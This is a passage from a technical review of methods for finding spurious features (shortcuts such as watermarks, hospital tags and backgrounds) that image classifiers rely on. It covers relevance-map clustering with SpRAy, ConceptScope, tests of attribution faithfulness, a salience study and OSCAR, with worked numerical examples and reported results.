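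The 20% for unsmiling people with a bold watermark is the worst result in the table, but the group seems more useful for finding the cue than for labelling images. Such images make up 2% of their class, so 30 random images would contain 0.6 of them on average, while SpRAy's group of 30 contained six. An investigator who inspected the group would have a much better chance of noticing the cue, although the other 24 images might suggest that the group had formed for another reason. A correction method that treated all 30 as having a bold watermark would mislabel most of them.

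SpRAy also performed poorly when neither group was rare. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, only about 67% of its labels for the healthy images were correct, compared with 50% for guessing, although these images came from the two hospitals in equal numbers and should have been easier to separate. Among the cancer images, SpRAy found nine of the ten from the rarer hospital.

These figures are also closer to a best case than to what an ordinary search would achieve. Delzer and Bender knew what the spurious features were, so they could keep adjusting the settings until the clusters matched them. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce some of the results.

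### Why some cues did not produce clusters

Delzer and Bender attribute much of the difference to the complexity of the cue. Background brightness is a single property visible throughout the image. Inferring a person's sex from a photograph involves many features, such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and the shape of the chin, and different images may show different ones. The relevance maps for ten blond men may therefore have little in common.

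The models also relied less on sex than on most of the other cues, so the maps had less to show. But weak reliance cannot explain the failure on the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling. That model correctly classified only 1% of the new images in its worst group, and the watermark was always in the same corner.

The watermark was also difficult because its opacity varies. Every CelebA Smiling picture has a watermark, with an opacity anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas the source tag on the horse pictures was either there or not. Delzer and Bender counted the watermark as bold above 0.5, so two pictures with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 belong to different groups even though they look practically the same and probably have similar maps. The boundary between small and large follicles causes the same problem. Some of the label errors may therefore come from dividing a continuous feature into two categories,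 which no clustering algorithm could do reliably without knowing the threshold.

Memorisation could also have affected the results, because the researchers clustered images that the models had been trained on. The models for symmetric CelebA Smiling and Follicles had not memorised their rare training images, and both datasets produced labels for all groups. The models for asymmetric CelebA Smiling and both versions of CelebA Blond had memorised theirs, and produced no labels. But the Squares models had memorised every training image, and their labels were almost perfect.

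### When another cue takes over

Some of the clusters reflected cues that nobody had planted. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all of these images happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of by the colour cast. On CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead of by sex.

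Chance can easily create such a correlation in a small dataset. Of the 500 images from the hospital with the black bars, 490 showed healthy tissue. If 20 of the 500 had a bar, the probability that all 20 showed healthy tissue would be about 67%, even if the bars had nothing to do with the tissue.

Delzer and Bender counted these clusters as failures because they did not match the planned labels, but in a real search the clusters might have been useful discoveries. The researchers had no labels for the new cues, so they could not measure how much the models relied on them. Even so, stopping at the first striking cluster is risky, because a conspicuous cue in a few images can draw attention away from one that causes far more errors.

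### Clustering by hand and by algorithm

Automatic clustering of the spectral embedding almost never produced usable labels. Delzer and Bender tried k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN. Only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, occasionally gave acceptable results. Outlining the groups by hand on a plot worked much better, and on Squares the outlined groups matched the true labels almost perfectly.

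The researchers suspect that the extreme difference in group sizes was the cause. K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between points and the centres of their clusters, which can favour splitting a large group over separating a small one. Suppose the spectral embedding has one dimension, 490 images are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 10 images with a spurious feature all lie at 14. Separating the two groups correctly gives a total of about 4,080, but cutting the large group in half and adding the ten images to the nearer half gives only about 1,430. K-means would therefore produce the wrong division, even though the gap between 10 and 14 is easy to see.

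In the plots, UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE, but it tended to break the large group into pieces, which could mislead someone who did not know how many groups to expect. t-SNE often arranged the images continuously from one end of the spurious feature to the other, without a clear boundary. Both methods worked best over a range of settings, so Delzer and Bender recommend making and comparing several plots.

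Manual selection also makes the result depend on who does it. Two people may draw the boundary of a group in different places, and neither can easily explain their choice well enough for others to reproduce it.

### The effect of the layer and the quality of the maps

The layer used for the maps affected the labels more than any other setting. On symmetric Squares, maps from the sixth layer arranged the images neatly by background brightness, while maps from the twelfth split the large group into fragments. For symmetric CelebA Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17 and Follicles, the best layer was usually one of the last two before the output.

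This fits the pattern Anders and colleagues suggested for VGG16, in which simple cues separate in earlier layers than complex ones. But Delzer and Bender still could not pick a layer in advance, so they had to try several and inspect the plot for each.

How easily a person could interpret the maps was a poor predictor of how well they clustered. On CelebA, some maps were easy to interpret but did not produce useful clusters, while on Squares, maps that looked worse often produced very good ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that clustering depends less on the quality of individual maps than on whether the maps are similar within a group and different between groups.

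Attribution maps that look worse can cluster better. Suppose one method spreads half of each map's relevance over irrelevant pixels, but always in the same pattern. The maps look poor, but the pattern adds nothing to the distance between them. Suppose another method puts all the relevance on the face, where it is easy to interpret, but on the eyes in one image and the chin in the next. These maps look better but are harder to cluster. Attractive heatmaps are therefore not enough reason to choose a method's settings.

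### How label errors affected later corrections

Delzer and Bender used the labels in four correction methods:

- DFR retrains the model's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO continues training with more weight on the groups where the model does badly.
- P-ClArC removes the direction in a hidden layer that represents the spurious feature.
- RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty for responding to that direction.

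A fifth method, CFKD, needs no group labels. It alters each image until the model changes its prediction, then asks an expert whether the class has really changed. If not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. (In the experiments, a model trained on balanced data took the place of the expert.)

The next table shows average group accuracy on new images, averaged over the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy labels. Average group accuracy gives each group equal weight, whatever its size.

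| Method | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD, which uses no group labels | 85.0% | 85.0% |

True labels improved accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the four methods that use labels, and SpRAy labels improved it by 7.8, about three quarters as much. This average leaves out the four versions where SpRAy did not produce good enough labels, and the gap between true and SpRAy labels was sometimes much larger. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, RR-ClArC reached 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy labels. On Follicles, it reached 79.8% with true labels and 68.8% with SpRAy labels, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%.

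Label errors don't explain all of these differences. On symmetric Squares, where the labels were nearly perfect, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy labels and 79.6% with the true ones. This is probably because the researchers chose among many corrected models by their accuracy on the validation images, which included only two from each minority group. A single mislabelled image, or one classified correctly by chance, could decide which model they chose.

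Mislabelled validation images also explain much of the failure on CelebA Smiling. Among the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores, one trained with SpRAy labels performed about as well on new images as the best model trained with true labels. The SpRAy labels were good enough for training, but the errors in the validation set led the researchers to choose a worse model. When only a few rare images are available, checking their validation labels by hand would take very little time and could prevent this.

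### Looking for outliers in the activations

Clustering relevance maps is not the only way to search for spurious features. Spectral signatures, a method designed to detect poisoned training data, uses the activations of a hidden layer. For all images with the same label, it finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. It then gives each image the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

where h contains the image's activations and h̄ is the average over the class. Images with high scores are suspected outliers.

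Anders and colleagues used this method in the grey-square test from the previous section. It found the square on relabelled pictures of other objects (AUC 1.0) but not on genuine aeroplanes (AUC about 0.5).

This can happen in a hidden layer with two neurons. Suppose the first neuron responds to ordinary differences between aeroplane pictures and has a variance of 9. The second is constant, except that the square raises it by 2 in a quarter of the pictures, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 2² = 0.75. The direction of greatest variation therefore follows the first neuron, which is unaffected by the square.

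If the marked pictures actually show frogs, the second neuron might rise by 10 instead of 2. Its variance is then 18.75, so v points along this neuron's axis. The marked pictures are 7.5 away from the average and score about 56, while the others are 2.5 away and score about 6.

If the model relies on the square, relevance can reveal it even on genuine aeroplanes. Suppose the second neuron again rises by only 2, and the "aeroplane" logit is 0.2 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. Multiplying by these weights gives the first neuron's relevance a variance of 0.36 and the second's a variance of 18.75, so the square becomes the main difference between the images.

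This is the main argument for clustering relevance to find Clever Hans behaviour, but it holds only if the model relies on the spurious feature strongly enough for that reliance to stand out. The CelebA results show that the reliance may not stand out even when the feature causes nearly all the errors.

### ConceptScope

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches the dataset without the classifier. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to list the visual concepts in a dataset and measure how often each occurs in a class.

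They first train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures. This network learns to rebuild its input from a few of many possible features, and each feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as sand or a turtle shell. A language model writes a short description of each feature from example images, but the calculation doesn't use these descriptions.

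To decide whether concept c belongs to the meaning of class y, they cover the places where it appears and measure how well CLIP still matches the image to the class name. They also try the reverse and keep only those places. With P for the strength of the match, the two results are

N = average of P(whole image) / P(image without c)

S = average of P(only c) / P(whole image)

The alignment score is the mean of N and S. Suppose that P for "sea turtle" is 0.30 for the whole image, 0.15 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. N is then 2 and S is 0.9, so the shell's score is 1.45. If P is 0.29 without the beach and 0.12 with only the beach, the beach's score is about 0.72.

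Concepts with unusually high scores for the class count as part of its meaning, and the rest count as context. A context concept counts as a "bias" concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% show the turtle underwater.

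Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with DOMINO, FACTS and ViG-Bias, three methods that look for groups of test images on which a trained classifier does badly. DOMINO describes these groups by matching images with text, and FACTS uses generated captions. Each class in the training data had its own spurious feature, such as a type of background. For a given class, each method had to find the test images that had another class's spurious feature. The table shows the proportion of each method's ten top-ranked images that had that feature. NICO++ contains objects in different surroundings, and the number after its name shows how strongly the feature and the class are linked in training.

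| Test data | DOMINO | FACTS | ViG-Bias | ConceptScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | 87.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NICO++ (75) | 24.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| NICO++ (90) | 24.0% | 60.8% | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| NICO++ (95) | 24.0% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |

ConceptScope did best on NICO++, while three methods had perfect scores on the two easier datasets. These results are not directly comparable with Delzer and Bender's. A method can score 100% here by ranking ten clear examples first, even if it would mislabel most of the rest. Choi and Lim did not test SpRAy.

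ConceptScope has an advantage over DOMINO, FACTS and ViG-Bias because it does not need test images that the classifier gets wrong. If every bird in the test set is in front of the sea, a classifier that relies on the sea will make no mistakes for the other three methods to find. ConceptScope can still detect that nearly all the birds are in front of the sea.

But it does not show whether a particular model uses that fact. For the PASCAL VOC horse pictures, it would give the same result for the Fisher vector model, which relied on the source tag, and the neural network, which did not. Choi and Lim provide some indirect evidence by dividing test images into four groups, according to whether the class's own concepts and its bias concepts are strong or weak. Across 34 ImageNet models, accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the class's own concepts were strong, lower still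 when only the bias concepts were, and lowest when both were weak. This suggests that missing context lowers accuracy and that a poor view of the object lowers it more. However, images with unusual surroundings may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

The method for finding bias concepts uses a threshold that depends on the other concepts in the same class, so almost every class will have a few concepts above it, even in a carefully balanced dataset. Across ImageNet and two collections of scene and food pictures, an average of 2.45 concepts per class exceeded it. The method also does not compare the class with other classes, so a background that is equally common in every class could count as a bias. And if CLIP recognises sea turtles partly by the beach, the beach may get a high alignment score and count as part of the turtle.

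ConceptScope can only find what CLIP represents well. To test this, Choi and Lim matched known attributes to the most suitable concept and measured the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. ConceptScope averaged 0.72 over six datasets, compared with 0.58 and 0.43 for two methods based on generated captions. It scored 0.83 for objects but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. Its concept maps have only 16 by 16 cells and locate small objects less well than large ones, which could be a problem for watermarks. For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the autoencoder on images from that field.

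ConceptScope might help where SpRAy failed on CelebA Blond. It gives every image a score for every concept, which could serve as a rough group label, and its F₁ score for facial attributes on CelebA was 0.81. To get that result, the researchers used labelled training images to choose the best concept and threshold for each attribute. An investigator without labels would have to choose these by looking at the images.

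## Whether a cluster shows what the model relies on

A cluster of X-rays with relevance on the hospital mark suggests that the model relies on the mark. This conclusion can be wrong in three ways:

- False alarm: the maps put relevance on the mark, but the model does not use it.
- Miss: the model uses a feature that gets little or no relevance, so clustering has nothing to find.
- Harmless cluster: the maps are correct, but the images in the group differ from the rest only in something like pose.

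Researchers call a map faithful when its scores match what the model uses. False alarms and misses are failures of faithfulness, but harmless clusters also occur with faithful maps. If a model recognises horses by their heads and half of the horses face left, relevance falls on the left in those maps and on the right in the others. Clustering may then split the class even though the model uses the same sensible feature throughout.

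### Maps of a known spurious background

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of whether attribution maps miss something a model relies on. The researchers pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When given test backgrounds with no animal in them, the network classified 97% correctly, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

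They tested 15 attribution methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and two versions of LRP, one with the ε rule and one with a preset mix of rules that used the flat rule at the input. They compared each map with an ideal map that had all its relevance on the background, using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The ε rule scored 0.65 and the mix 0.69. Eleven of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

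Most of the methods therefore detected the background, but it was easy to detect because it was large and the researchers knew where to look. The comparison did not include a network that ignored the background, so it could not reveal false positives.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, but not LRP, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings with these three methods were 4, 4 and 3 respectively for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the flawed model's maps did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

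### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied the case where an investigator does not know what the spurious feature is. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), as well as a concept-based method and one that ranks training examples by influence. They did not test LRP or clustering.

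They first measured reliance without maps, by adding the feature to images that the network assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class linked to the feature. A network counted as relying on the feature if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. The table shows the range of SSIM scores across the four attribution methods when the feature was a tag.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
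|---|---|---|
| Tagged images, network that relies on the tag, compared with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tagged images, normal network, compared with the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Untagged images, the two networks' maps compared with each other | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The second row is good evidence of false alarms. On dog pictures, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than did those of the network that relied on the tag (0.71). The tag may still have moved the normal network's logits a little, but it rarely changed a prediction.

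The third row is for an investigator who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning in this case. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so some of the maps differed between the two networks. But this difference doesn't help someone who has only one of the networks and doesn't know what its maps should look like.

All the methods had trouble with the blurred background. In a study with 200 participants, those who did not know about the possible spurious features did not clearly reject the flawed model, whichever explanation they saw. Those who did know rejected it only when they had the concept-based method, which requires the user to name the concept to test.

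Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain information people cannot see. For each of three artificial features, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of maps on one collection of simple shapes and for at least 98% on another. On the second, it was equally accurate for images from unaffected classes that did not contain the feature.

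This is strong evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned. However, the classifier learned from 140 example networks, all tested for the same feature, whereas an investigator usually has only one network and does not know which feature to look for.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the use of SSIM. In a test with simple shapes, random heatmaps scored 0.965 against the ideal map, almost as high as a perfect method would. This may affect the results of Adebayo and colleagues less, because they found almost no similarity between random images of the kind they used.

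Clustering solves part of the problem of unknown features. It can group tagged images without anyone knowing about the tag, as it did with the padded aeroplane pictures. It does not help if the dataset has no tagged images or if the maps miss the feature. It also can't correct false alarms, because maps that wrongly highlight the tag may cluster just as well as maps that correctly highlight it.

### The 2026 salience study

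*Feature salience*, by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, tests whether a watermark stands out in relevance maps because the model has learned to use it or simply because it is conspicuous. The researchers used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to create three datasets:

- confounded, with a light, translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each class
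- clean, with no watermarks

Twenty-five convolutional networks were trained on each dataset, with five random splits and five sets of starting weights. Networks trained on the confounded data had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same confound but 0.79 on balanced ones, so they relied on the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

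The researchers then explained every test image both with and without a watermark, using Deconvolution (another variant of the gradient), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, and LRP with either the ε rule or the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1). They took the absolute values of the relevance and divided the average for the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average relevance. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for an edge-detection filter and for the image's brightness values, neither of which involves a model.

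The table shows the average ratios for watermarked cat pictures. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the ratio came from whether the test image had a watermark, and how much came from the network's training dataset. Those two columns cover both classes, but only the confounded and balanced networks.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | Clean | Variation due to watermark | Variation due to training |
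|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 67% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |
| Image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

Without a watermark, the same area had a ratio of about 1 to 1.2. The watermark therefore attracted relevance whether or not it had been useful in training, and most of all in networks trained on images without watermarks. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

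Another experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. But with the ε rule and Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the relevance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the watermark extra relevance.

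A single pixel shows why this can happen. If a bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, gradient times input gives it a score of 0.9. If the encoding is reversed, the pixel's value becomes 0.1, and an equivalent model has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. The output is still 0.9, but the pixel's score is now −0.1 and the bias contributes the rest. The ε rule is close to gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it has the same weakness.

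Clark and colleagues repeated the test with a change that affects the whole image. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and represented each by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded data had an AUC of 0.97 on similarly confounded images and 0.64 on balanced ones.

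Four of the five methods assigned the lightness channel more relevance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the network's training data. Only Deconvolution behaved as hoped, assigning lightness extra relevance in both darkened and brightened images when the network was trained on the confounded data and showing no clear difference otherwise.

### What this means for a cluster of watermarked images

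Clark and colleagues looked for the pattern that accounted for most of the variation among the maps of 1,440 watermarked images, but did not cluster the maps. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for every method and every training dataset. Since the watermark was in the same place in all these images, the variation presumably came from how strongly it appeared in each map. Clustering could therefore split watermarked images by how much the watermark contrasts with the background.

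If a dataset contains both watermarked and unmarked images, their attribution maps would differ whether or not the watermark had been useful in training. A watermark cluster alone is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the watermark. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. If a cluster would appear in 90% of cases where the model relies on the watermark and 80% of cases where it does not, finding one raises the chance only to about 33%.

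Conspicuous marks do not always produce clusters. Both classifiers received the same horse photographs with the same source tags, but only the Fisher vector model's maps separated the tagged images.

No reply to the study seems to have appeared yet, but one objection is that a map can be correct to assign relevance to a watermark even if the network never saw watermarks in training. The AUC of the clean networks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark affected their outputs, and a faithful map should show this. The study is stronger evidence that maps fail to reveal a feature's role in the training data than that they are wrong about the model.

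Taking absolute values also discards the sign of the relevance, which is useful. In a network trained on the confounded data, the watermark should count fairly consistently as evidence for "dog", but there is no reason to expect this in a network trained on balanced data. In Delzer and Bender's signed LRP maps, a bold watermark similarly counted as evidence for "Smiling". Testing whether the signs are consistent might have separated the networks better.

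The study also used a single LRP rule throughout each network and only one type of architecture. A mix of rules might work better, but the researchers deliberately chose common default settings because investigators in practice have no labelled spurious features to tune them on.

### Features that only remove noise

Some features help a model without being correlated with the label. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. For example, suppose that disease makes a spot on the lungs brighter, but so does a shorter exposure of the film. A second measurement, taken in an empty corner, depends only on the exposure:

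x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Here y is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and d is the effect of exposure, which is 2 or −2 equally often in both groups. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals y. The corner alone gives no information about y, because x₂ has the same distribution in both groups.

The relevance maps still show the corner. Under the 0 rule, a sick patient's map is (3, −2) when d is 2 and (−1, 2) when d is −2. These maps are 5.7 apart, so clustering would divide the sick patients by exposure. The maps are faithful, since setting x₂ to 0 when d is 2 changes the output from 1 to 3. But it would be a mistake to call the corner a spurious feature and remove it, because the model would then be f = x₁, which gives the wrong sign for half of the patients.

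A translucent watermark over an animal could work in the same way, because a network might use the watermark's visible parts to subtract it from the rest of the image. Clark and colleagues warn against "correcting" such a model. But suppression does not explain most of their results, because relevance on the watermark was highest in networks that could not have learned it.

They also point out a problem with common tests of faithfulness, which remove the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure how much the model's performance drops. Wilming and colleagues showed in 2023 that these tests reward methods for highlighting suppressors. Telling a suppressor from a spurious feature requires checking the labels as well as the model:

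| | The output changes with the feature | The output does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the label | Spurious feature or real evidence | Correlation that the model ignores |
| Not correlated with the label | Suppressor or accidental sensitivity | Irrelevant feature |

Expert knowledge is still necessary to separate spurious features from real evidence.

### Models altered to change their maps

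A model's maps can also change completely while its predictions on real data stay the same. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the data and a model computes f = x₁. Adding 10(x₂ − x₁) gives f = −9x₁ + 10x₂, which has the same output on every real image. For an image with both pixels at 1, however, the map changes from (1, 0) to (−9, 10). Replacing 10 with other numbers can produce any map whose scores add up to 1.

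Anders, Pasliev and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). For any classifier, there is another that behaves the same on the data but has manipulated maps.

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) retrained a chest X-ray network with a penalty that pushed its Grad-CAM maps either towards or away from areas outlined by radiologists. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the AUC was 0.87 in both cases. The hit rate, which measures how often a map's strongest point lies in the outlined area, was 93% in one case and 0% in the other. Similar accuracy therefore does not guarantee similar maps. The result does not prove that either set of maps was false, because the two networks may really have used different parts of the image.

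LRP maps changed least in a wider comparison of four methods, which did not include Grad-CAM. LRP may be more robust, or its maps may just be harder to change with this kind of training.

Deliberate manipulation is mainly a concern when an investigator audits someone else's model, but it also affects how to edit images. Setting only x₂ to 0 changes the altered model's output from 1 to −9, even though the two pixels have the same value in every real image. Edited images should therefore look as much like real data as possible.

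### Checks that turn a cluster into evidence

The following checks start with the cheapest. None of them is enough alone.

1. Repeat the clustering without the trained model's knowledge. Cluster the images themselves and the output of an edge filter. If the same group appears, the feature may simply be conspicuous. Then replace some of the model's weights with random ones and compute new maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends such a sanity check for every image attribution method, because a map that fails it does not depend on what the model has learned. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that methods which add up only positive contributions are insensitive to the weights of the upper layers, so the positive-only rule needs this check most.

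2. Count the feature in the whole dataset, not just in the cluster. In the invented X-ray data, the mark appears on 300 of 1,000 images with pneumonia and 10 of 1,000 without. If it appeared on 300 of each, it could not be a spurious feature for pneumonia on its own.

3. Remove the feature and measure the change in the logit, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Cover an equally large area elsewhere for comparison, since any edit may disturb the model. A small change does not clear the feature if the image contains a substitute for it.

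4. Insert the feature into images of other classes. Suppose the model correctly finds no pneumonia in 960 unmarked images. If adding the mark changes 840 of these predictions to pneumonia, the score is 87.5%, above the threshold that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2022. If a different letter of the same size changes only 30, the model is responding to this particular mark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar test, which adds a patch to pictures of ships and measures how many the model then mistakes for dogs.

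5. Make the same edits with a comparison model. If inserting the mark raises the logit for pneumonia by 3 in the suspect model and by 0.4 in the comparison model, most of the effect comes from what the suspect model learned. The comparison model can learn from data without the feature, but data in which it is equally common in every class may be better. In the salience study, networks that had never seen a watermark reacted to it as something new.

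6. Test the suspicion across the dataset, using images that played no part in the clustering. Someone who inspects dozens of clusters will find some that look suspicious by chance. Accuracy for each group label shows whether the feature causes mistakes, and the size of the minority groups shows how precise this estimate can be.

A more demanding version of the comparison uses a series of models. *Hide and Seek* (2026) injects a shortcut into the training data at 11 rates from 0% to 100% and checks whether attributions to real concepts change as the models rely more on the shortcut. The correlation for its own method was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, another image collection. None of three versions of a competing method tracked the change reliably on both datasets.

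### OSCAR, a test across the dataset

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced OSCAR, which uses relevance maps to test a specific suspicion about a whole dataset. It compares three models:

- the test model, which may rely on a shortcut
- an attribute model, which learns to predict the suspected feature, such as a person's sex
- a baseline model, which learns the same task as the test model from balanced data

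OSCAR computes a map for every test image with each model and divides the maps into regions. It ranks the regions in each map by their average relevance, then takes each region's median rank over all images. This gives one list of ranks per model. In an invented example, the models might rank five parts of the face like this, with 1 for the most important:

| Region | Baseline (hair colour) | Test model (hair colour) | Attribute model (sex) |
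|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Forehead | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Eyes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mouth | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chin | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The test model's ranks have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the attribute model. Some of this agreement might be due to features that any model of hair colour uses, so OSCAR calculates a partial correlation. It predicts the ranks of the test and attribute models from those of the baseline, then correlates what is left over. This is equivalent to

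ρ = (r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

where r is an ordinary correlation and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models. In the example, r_TB is −0.7 and r_AB is −0.9, so the partial correlation is 0.87. The test model departs from the baseline in much the same way as the attribute model does.

To check whether chance could produce such a value, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong. It also resamples the images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. The shuffling test may make a correlation look more significant than it is, because it treats neighbouring regions as independent. Most of the experiments use Grad-CAM, whose maps are so coarse that dividing an enlarged one into 256 cells adds little information.

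Achara and colleagues tested the method on three combinations of task and attribute. For the first two, the test model's 10,000 training images included only 25 from each minority group. The table gives the range of partial correlations across different ways of dividing the images.

| Task and attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair and sex (CelebA) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
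| Fluid around the lungs and sex (chest X-rays) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease and sex (brain scans) | 0.89 | Not tested |

They then made the training data more balanced by increasing each minority group in steps from 25 to 2,000 images. Accuracy in the worst group rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for CelebA. This is better evidence than the high values alone, because the measure changed along with the models' reliance on sex.

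A common alternative, training a simple classifier to predict a person's sex from the ResNet50 network's last hidden layer, failed this test. On CelebA, the classifier's AUC was 0.982 for the biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one. Both models therefore contained information about sex, even though the balanced one was much more accurate in the group where it performed worst.

OSCAR also scores each region by its contribution to the partial correlation. On CelebA, the lower part of the face scored highest. To test these scores, Achara and colleagues used them to reduce the influence of suspicious regions inside the trained network and strengthen that of regions linked to the real task. They compared this with making the same adjustment using scores moved to random places.

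| Model and data | Worst group, unchanged | With OSCAR's scores | With displaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first result is strong evidence that the highlighted regions mattered to the model. The X-ray results are much weaker, perhaps because signs of a person's sex are spread over the image and the fluid is not always in the same place.

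OSCAR is partly protected against the salience problem because it compares all three models' maps of the same images. A conspicuous watermark should receive relevance in the baseline's maps too, and the partial correlation removes agreement that the baseline can account for. However, two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, so agreement between their maps on the chin does not prove that the test model uses the person's sex.

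The method cannot replace clustering, because someone has to name the suspected feature and label it in the training images. But it can be used after clustering, with the feature found in a cluster as the attribute. It might also work for features that clustering misses, such as sex in CelebA, for which SpRAy produced no usable labels.

OSCAR also needs aligned images, so that a given region shows roughly the same thing in each one. Its median ranks can hide a shortcut that the model uses in only a few images, and Achara and colleagues suggest combining OSCAR with methods for finding such subsets. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses this by studying how a trained model's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image.
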